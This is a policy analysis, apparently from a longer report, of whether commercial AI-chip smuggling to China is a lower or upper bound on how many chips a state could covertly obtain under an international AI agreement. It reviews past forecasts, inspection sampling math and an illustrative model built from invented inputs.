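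The same comment gives a roughly 10 percent chance that a covert project would surpass top human experts by 2040 without detection, and a roughly 50 percent chance that the agreement would dissolve or seriously weaken by then. On these figures, a hidden stockpile might be more useful as insurance against the agreement ending than as a way to win while it lasted.

### Whether governments would enforce the rules

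All of this assumes that governments would react strongly to a violation. MIRI thinks leaders who feared human extinction would spend billions of dollars on better verification and might threaten to destroy another country's AI infrastructure. It considers the lack of political will a greater obstacle than any technical problem. It accepts that some chips would leak, but hopes the number would be too small to matter.

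Friedman doubts that shared fear would be enough. Friedman argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give the other states a reason to keep the agreement as leaders and relative power change. The plan in *AI 2040* would require governments to account for about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Friedman cites the project's assessment that work on several of the necessary systems has not started or is behind schedule. *AI 2040* gives its plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

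An international agreement can include strong inspection rights that its members never use. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and the host cannot refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded one. Governments may hesitate to accuse a powerful country on uncertain evidence, especially if they fear a reciprocal inspection or the collapse of the agreement.

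A state that expected such hesitation could proceed with much less than a 90 percent chance of avoiding exposure. It could accept several discoveries, as commercial smugglers do, and keep buying as long as the other parties preferred to treat the discovered cases as private crimes. Their tolerance would probably have limits, since a government that ignored 2,000 hidden chips might not ignore 100,000, and the state could find those limits only by testing them.

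## Whether the commercial record is a lower bound, an upper bound or neither

In general, the number of chips smuggled for profit is neither a minimum nor a maximum for what a government could obtain. A government has more money and power than any broker, which suggests it could obtain more, but private smugglers have a whole market to sell to and no treaty inspectors to fear, which suggests it could obtain less. Which bound is closer to the truth depends mostly on how strictly other governments would be tracking chips while the state was buying them.

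### What a bound would mean here

A number is a lower bound on a quantity if the quantity cannot be smaller, and an upper bound if the quantity cannot be larger. A bound can be far from the true value. Zero, for example, is a lower bound on the number of chips any state could obtain. The ends of a confidence interval are not bounds, because the true value can fall outside the interval. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for chips smuggled to China in 2025 runs from 110,000 to 751,000, which leaves about a one-in-twenty chance that the true number was below 110,000.

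The number of chips a state could obtain in secret also depends on the state, the period, the enforcement it would face and the risk it would accept. A government that accepts a 50 percent risk of exposure can buy more than one that accepts only 10 percent. Let *X* be the most chips that a particular government could obtain in a particular period at a risk it accepts. The commercial record is a lower bound if *X* is always at least as large as the number of chips smuggled commercially in a period of the same length, and an upper bound if *X* is never larger than that number.

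Discussions of smuggling often mix up *X* with two other quantities.

| Quantity | Best available figure |
|---|---|
| Chips in public allegations | 157,000 in 2024 and 2025 |
| Estimated chips smuggled to China | 280,000 in 2025, and 466,000 in total through 2025 |
| Chips a state could obtain in secret (*X*) | No estimate from data; MIRI's guess for all chips that would escape an agreement is 10,000 to 500,000 H100e |

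Epoch AI calls the total of allegedly smuggled chips "neither a ceiling nor a floor" for the estimated number smuggled, because some allegations may be false and much smuggling probably goes unnoticed.

Trade statistics offer a separate check on the scale of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the Supermicro scheme's average of about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought roughly 100,000 chips. Two countries' records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port. Still, this estimate doesn't rely on indictments or interviews with dealers, and it covers only one route into China.

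A training cluster is an accumulated stock of chips, so comparing it with one year's flow of smuggled chips can mislead in either direction. A state that obtained 20,000 chips a year would have 100,000 after five years, minus any that had failed. Stocks are also hard to measure. Epoch AI found in April that inconsistent data had inflated its estimate of the world's total by around 1 million H100e, or 5 percent (*Changelog*, 2026). That error was larger than its median estimate of everything smuggled to China.

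### The argument for a lower bound

The argument for a lower bound is that a state can do whatever its firms did, add resources they lacked, and seize the chips they have already brought in. If all three premises are true, the state should end up with at least as many chips as the smugglers delivered.

A state could probably carry out any one of the schemes in the indictments, but it is less clear that it could match the trade's total. The 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 came from many people who found suppliers independently, and a ministry that hired only some of them would get fewer chips. Their independence also protected the trade from investigators. At Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 percent, about 350,000 of the 466,000 chips smuggled through 2025 remain undiscovered, partly because exposing one dealer did not lead investigators to the others. A single program with one paymaster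 would lose some of that protection.

The state could instead leave the smugglers alone and buy from them. Part of the premise would then hold, but the state would get only the share of the market it could take without anyone noticing. If that were a quarter of the 2025 volume, the state would get 70,000 chips a year.

Whether the premise holds also depends on the state. Grunewald and Aird note that China polices its land borders more strictly than most of its neighbors do, and that this obstacle would disappear if Beijing backed the smuggling. Other governments have far less smuggling to build on, and the Chinese total is clearly not a lower bound for Russia. CNAS cites a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that several Chinese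 companies also claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. A covert Russian program could buy from these companies, but it would then depend on sellers whom Beijing could question or shut down.

Additional resources cannot reduce what a state could obtain, because it need not use them. But they may add less than they seem to. Deccan Chronicle describes reported help to chip buyers from the Chinese intelligence ministry, which would already have contributed to the commercial volumes. More importantly, a covert state program faces an additional constraint, the need for secrecy. If secrecy reduces the number of chips the state can obtain by more than the additional resources increase it, *X* falls below the commercial total, even though the state could do everything the smugglers did.

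### Taking chips that are already in the country

Commandeering smuggled chips could make up for this, because the smugglers would already have taken the risks abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of chips were smuggled to China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing capacity. If the government could take all of them unnoticed, the commercial record would be a lower bound on the government's stock, apart from chips that had broken.

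Smuggled chips would suit a covert program better than China's other chips, because other governments are less likely to know that China has them. Those governments know roughly how many H20s Nvidia sold to China and can estimate how many chips Huawei has made, so they would expect to see those chips in China's declarations. But the sales records for a smuggled server may place it in Malaysia, or with a company that no longer exists.

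The government would first have to find the chips. Dealers have sold many of them in lots of a few hundred, but Chinese officials may have a list of importers that would make them easier to find. China's customs service recorded the $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, even though most of them were missing from Malaysia's export figures. Some of the chips belong to public institutions. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies direct acquisition by universities as one route into China, and a ministry could presumably reassign a public university's servers without compensating a private owner. But the known university contracts cover only dozens of chips.

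The larger difficulty is that many people would notice. If a typical owner had 250 smuggled chips, collecting 100,000 would involve 400 owners, each with engineers and customers who would wonder where the servers had gone. Taking the chips from a few large technology companies would involve fewer owners, but foreign analysts watch those companies most closely. A sudden fall in their computing capacity might show in the models they released or the prices they charged. Officials could instead leave the chips in place and order the owners to run the program's work on them. The program would then depend on each company's staff keeping quiet and on inspectors not visiting those data centers.

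The smuggled chips would also be a mix of A100s, H100s and newer types. A program could use each type separately, for instance to run many copies of a trained model, but would struggle to combine them efficiently in one large training run.

Chinese companies get some of their computing power by remotely using chips in foreign data centers, where Chinese officials cannot take them. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity.

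If China's government could quietly seize a fifth of the smuggled stock, it would get about 93,000 chips, or 132,000 H100e. That is about half the computing power of a program with 100,000 B300s, so seizure is a serious possibility. But large-scale seizure could work only once, since companies would then be reluctant to buy more smuggled chips that the state might take. It would also not help a government whose companies had not already smuggled chips.

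### The argument for an upper bound

The opposite argument, that the commercial record is an upper bound, relies on competition between smugglers. If a reseller had been willing to sell more chips at the going price, some smuggler would already have bought them. A government that has to stay hidden can use only some of the smugglers' sources, so it should get fewer chips than they did.

Evidence from 2024 suggests that smugglers had not taken every chip available. CNAS found that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks for them, not months. (Epoch AI's resale prices are higher, at 1.5 to 2 times what the server makers charged.) If smugglers had run out of sources, prices should have been much higher and waits much longer. Chinese demand seems to have limited the trade that year at least as much as supply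 did, probably because companies could still buy the H20 legally. A state that wanted more chips in 2024 could probably have obtained them.

By late 2026 the claim was more plausible. Dealers in Shenzhen were quoting about five times the American price for B300 servers and had none in stock. A state that entered the market then would mostly have taken chips from other Chinese buyers.

Even in a shortage, a state could get more chips than smugglers can. Grunewald and Aird expected Nvidia to make about 5 million of its newest chips in 2025. If that was right, smugglers took less than 6 percent of them. The rest went to customers the sellers trusted, and a front company that had spent years building a real cloud business might have been one of them. Grunewald and Aird also note that countries closely aligned with China might actively help it smuggle chips. A broker would struggle to get such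 help from a foreign government.

The need to hide reduces what a state can buy, but the commercial figures already include part of that reduction because private smugglers have also had to deceive manufacturers, customs officers and American investigators. A covert program would lose only the additional chips that a smuggler would risk buying and a state would not.

The upper-bound argument is therefore weak for a state buying under the conditions of 2024 and stronger for one buying in a tight market. It would be strongest under an agreement, where governments might monitor the manufacturers and every large data center. But the commercial record might then be too far above *X* to be much use as a limit.

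### The forecast of October 2023

One published forecast of state-linked smuggling can now be checked. In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated how many advanced AI chips "China-linked actors" could smuggle in 2025 if they aimed for large quantities and governments took no new measures against them. The term covered anyone connected to the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, including people the state only tacitly endorsed. Their median estimate was 5,500 chips, with a 95 percent interval from 150 to 200,000. They gave about a 20 percent chance that the number would exceed 25,000.

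Epoch AI's later median for 2025 is 280,000, about 51 times as high and above the top of the forecast's interval. The true number could still be inside that interval, because Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain. If that uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, the chance that smugglers brought in fewer than 200,000 chips is a little over one in four.

Epoch AI's figure is also an estimate, and it relies partly on inputs from a model that Grunewald helped build. But the forecast's median for the year looks far too low even without that figure, because the Supermicro scheme alone allegedly moved nearly three times as many chips in three weeks.

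The forecast came from two scenarios, one relying on shell companies and the other on cloud companies acting as fronts. CNAS later modeled two similar routes.

| Assumption for 2025 | Central value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Shell companies** | | |
| Distributors in suitable countries | 21 in 2023, growing by a factor of 1.7 | growth of 1 to 3 |
| Chance that a distributor is selling to shell companies at any given time | 60% | |
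| Shell companies per distributor | 3 | 0.3 to 35 |
| Chips per shell company per year | 100 | 10 to 1,000 |
| **Cloud fronts** | | |
| Fronts in operation | 2 | 0.4 to 14 |
| Chips per front per year | 8,000 | 1,000 to 60,000 |
| Share diverted | 80% | 40% to 99% |
| **Both scenarios** | | |
| Chips lost on the way | 2% | 0.1% to 12% |

The central values for the cloud fronts give

2 × 8,000 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 12,500 chips,

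close to the median of 14,000 in Grunewald and Aird's simulation. The values for the shell companies multiply to about 6,300, although the simulation's median for that scenario was only 1,500.

The forecast's assumption about order size was clearly too low. The Southeast Asian firm in the Supermicro case allegedly bought about 80,000 chips in two years, and Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000 in about three. That is 40,000 to 45,000 chips a year each, at least five times what the forecast assumed for a front. Grunewald and Aird thought fronts would avoid orders large enough to make the news. Megaspeed may have kept most of its chips, since only 37 percent are reportedly missing, but 37 percent of 45,000 chips a year is still more than twice what the forecast expected a typical front to divert.

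Larger orders explain only part of the error. With 40,000 chips per front and the other assumptions unchanged, two fronts would have diverted about 63,000 chips, and reaching 280,000 would take about nine. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of five for the size of each operation and about four and a half for the number of operations. Many small dealers, rather than more cloud companies, could have supplied the extra chips. Some dealers were much larger than the forecast's shell companies. The brokers known as William and Mike handled 2,400 and 4,800 chips, compared with the assumed 100 a year for each shell company.

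Grunewald and Aird then made their forecast worse by setting their overall median well below the 14,000 from the cloud scenario, partly because they suspected that large-scale smuggling was harder in practice than it looked. They had also expected the shortage of AI chips to ease within a few years, but demand kept growing, and so did the rewards for smuggling.

A related forecast was also too low. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) predicted that a concerted effort would bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. In 2025, CNAS reported that its analysts' median forecast for 2024 had been 12,500 smuggled chips. It now estimated that year's total at about 140,000, eleven times as many. The two forecasts had overlapping authors and used similar models, so they count as closer to one mistake than two.

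CNAS may have underestimated the cloud fronts a second time. Its 2025 model gave only about a 20 percent chance that smugglers had used them on a large scale in 2024 alongside the smaller dealers. That estimate was low because press reports were overwhelmingly about dealers, and a model built on press reports will tend to leave out the largest schemes. Nine months later, prosecutors described a company that had allegedly been buying servers in bulk since 2024.

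The forecast was for a deliberate effort linked to the state, but the people who exceeded it seem to have worked mainly for profit. In 2023, CNAS described Chinese smuggling as the work of independent entrepreneurs rather than sophisticated state-backed networks, and expected large volumes only once more organized efforts began. Judging by the public evidence, the entrepreneurs reached those volumes first. Anyone who makes a cautious guess for each route a state might use is likely to miss how quickly a profitable trade can grow.

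This was one forecast about one product during an extraordinary boom in demand, so it doesn't show that forecasts of secret procurement are generally fifty times too low. The smugglers could also sell openly in China and lose a shipment without losing their business. A government hiding chips from treaty inspectors could do neither, so the forecast's failure is weak evidence about how many chips such a government could get. It is better evidence that the uncertainty is wide, which is a reason to doubt any confident claim that a state could obtain only a few thousand chips.

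### A calculation with invented inputs

The advantages and handicaps of a state buyer can be combined in a simple product:

chips per year = *B* × *m* × *f* × *s* × *r*

Here *B* is the number of chips smuggled commercially in a year, *m* is the effect of paying more, *f* is the effect of state-run front companies, *s* is the share of purchases still possible when the buyer must stay hidden, and *r* is the share still possible under enforcement at the time. The value of *B* is Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 for 2025. The other values are invented, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

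If *m* is 1.41, the effect of doubling the price at an elasticity of 0.5, and *f* is 1.5, a state with no handicap would get 280,000 × 1.41 × 1.5, or about 592,000 chips a year. The table applies different handicaps to this figure and converts the results at 1.7 H100e per chip, the average in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

| Secrecy factor *s* | Regime factor *r* | Chips per year | H100e per year |
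|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 415,000 | 711,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 178,000 | 305,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 41,000 | 71,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 18,000 | 30,000 |

Money and fronts together multiply the commercial volume by about 2.1, so the commercial record understates what the state could get only if *s* × *r* is above 1 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.47. If the product is lower, the record overstates what the state could get. Only the top row of the table is above 0.47.

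The closest published comparison for a leading developer is xAI, which held about 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A state in the top row would match that in about eleven months, and one in the bottom row in about 22 years. A program with 100,000 B300s would have 250,000 H100e, which the first state would reach in about four months and the second in about eight years.

xAI's holdings are larger than any one training cluster that the company could have built from them, so a state could train a competitive model with less. But leading developers' clusters keep growing. In 2023, CNAS thought that a lab needed thousands or tens of thousands of chips to develop a frontier model, and the bottom row's 18,000 chips would have met that standard in a year. A program that took eight years to collect its chips would probably find that the frontier had moved far beyond it, unless an agreement had stopped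 the frontier from moving.

A middle case, with *s* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.3, gives about 89,000 chips a year. To show which input matters most, each row below changes one and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Low and high values | Chips per year | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial volume *B* | 110,000 and 751,000 | 35,000 to 238,000 | 6.8 |
| Higher prices *m* | 1 and 2 | 63,000 to 126,000 | 2.0 |
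| State fronts *f* | 1 and 2 | 59,000 to 118,000 | 2.0 |
| Secrecy *s* | 0.3 and 0.7 | 53,000 to 124,000 | 2.3 |
| Regime *r* | 0.1 and 1 | 30,000 to 296,000 | 10 |

The regime matters most, followed by the uncertainty about how much commercial smuggling there was. The state's special advantages matter much less. This ranking depends partly on the chosen ranges. For example, *s* would matter as much as *r* if a government insisted on near-certain secrecy and could therefore use only 7 percent of the smugglers' sources. But money or front companies would need a surprisingly wide range to matter as much as the regime, because the high prices of 2026 seem to have brought in little extra supply.

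### What the regime factor might be

A regime factor of 1 represents enforcement as it was in 2025, which was weak. According to CNAS, BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024 and a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. CNAS estimates that smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much on their operations as BIS could spend on enforcing the chip controls.

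Enforcement has tightened since then. Malaysia introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a seizure of servers falsely declared as electric components. If they were B300 servers at the American price, the shipment held about 180 chips. At Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, smugglers moved that many about every six hours. The seizure alone hardly changes *r*, but the permits and the new American license rules for Southeast Asia may deter many shipments.

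Grunewald and Aird's 2023 forecast gives a rough idea of what stronger national enforcement could do. They expected their six proposed measures, including a registry of exported chips and a larger budget for BIS, to cut the chance of more than 25,000 smuggled chips in 2025 from one in five to one in twenty or less. If the measures shifted their whole distribution down without changing its shape, the median would fall from 5,500 to about 1,300, which implies an *r* of at most 0.24. This is only weak support for the number, because their forecast turned out to be far too low. But they were judging export controls that one country enforces mostly alone, and an agreement could go much further.

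Random inspections show how an agreement might push *r* down to 0.1. Suppose a registry lists *S* chips, and *N* of them are no longer where it places them. CNAS calculates the number of random checks needed to find at least one missing chip with probability *p* as

ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *N* ÷ *S*)

If 10,000 of 1 million chips are missing, inspectors need 229 checks for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 100,000 are missing from the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, they need about 464, which an international inspectorate could easily manage. Both figures assume that the registry is complete and that every chip is equally likely to be checked. Inspectors would not know who had taken a missing chip, and its owner might claim that it had broken and been scrapped. But repeated gaps at one company would give them a place to start,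 and a state would find it hard to divert large numbers of registered chips for long.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the five inputs assumes they are independent, which they are not. Strict enforcement would make fronts riskier and reduce the number of sellers, and a state that needed more secrecy could not spend its money as freely. The bottom rows of the first table apply the full bonus for money and fronts under strict enforcement, so they probably overestimate what the state could procure.

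The calculation may also count some state help twice. If a third of the 280,000 chips arrived only because the Chinese state helped, the 415,000 in the top row should be about 276,000, nearly the same as the starting commercial volume.

A larger problem is that *B* is the volume of the whole market, so the product assumes that the state could replace all the smugglers or take everything they deliver. If commercial buyers still got three quarters of the chips, the figure in the top row would fall to about 104,000 a year, well below the commercial record even with no agreement in force. A state might do better by setting up its own fronts beside the existing trade, but those fronts would compete with the smugglers for the same resellers and cooperative employees.

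The regime factor can also change while the state is buying. Suppose a program with a secrecy factor of 0.5 buys for two years under the conditions of 2025 and then for five years under an agreement with an *r* of 0.1. It would obtain about 592,000 chips in the first two years and 148,000 in the next five. Four fifths of the stock would therefore predate the agreement, so the total would depend mostly on the regime factor while the agreement was being negotiated.
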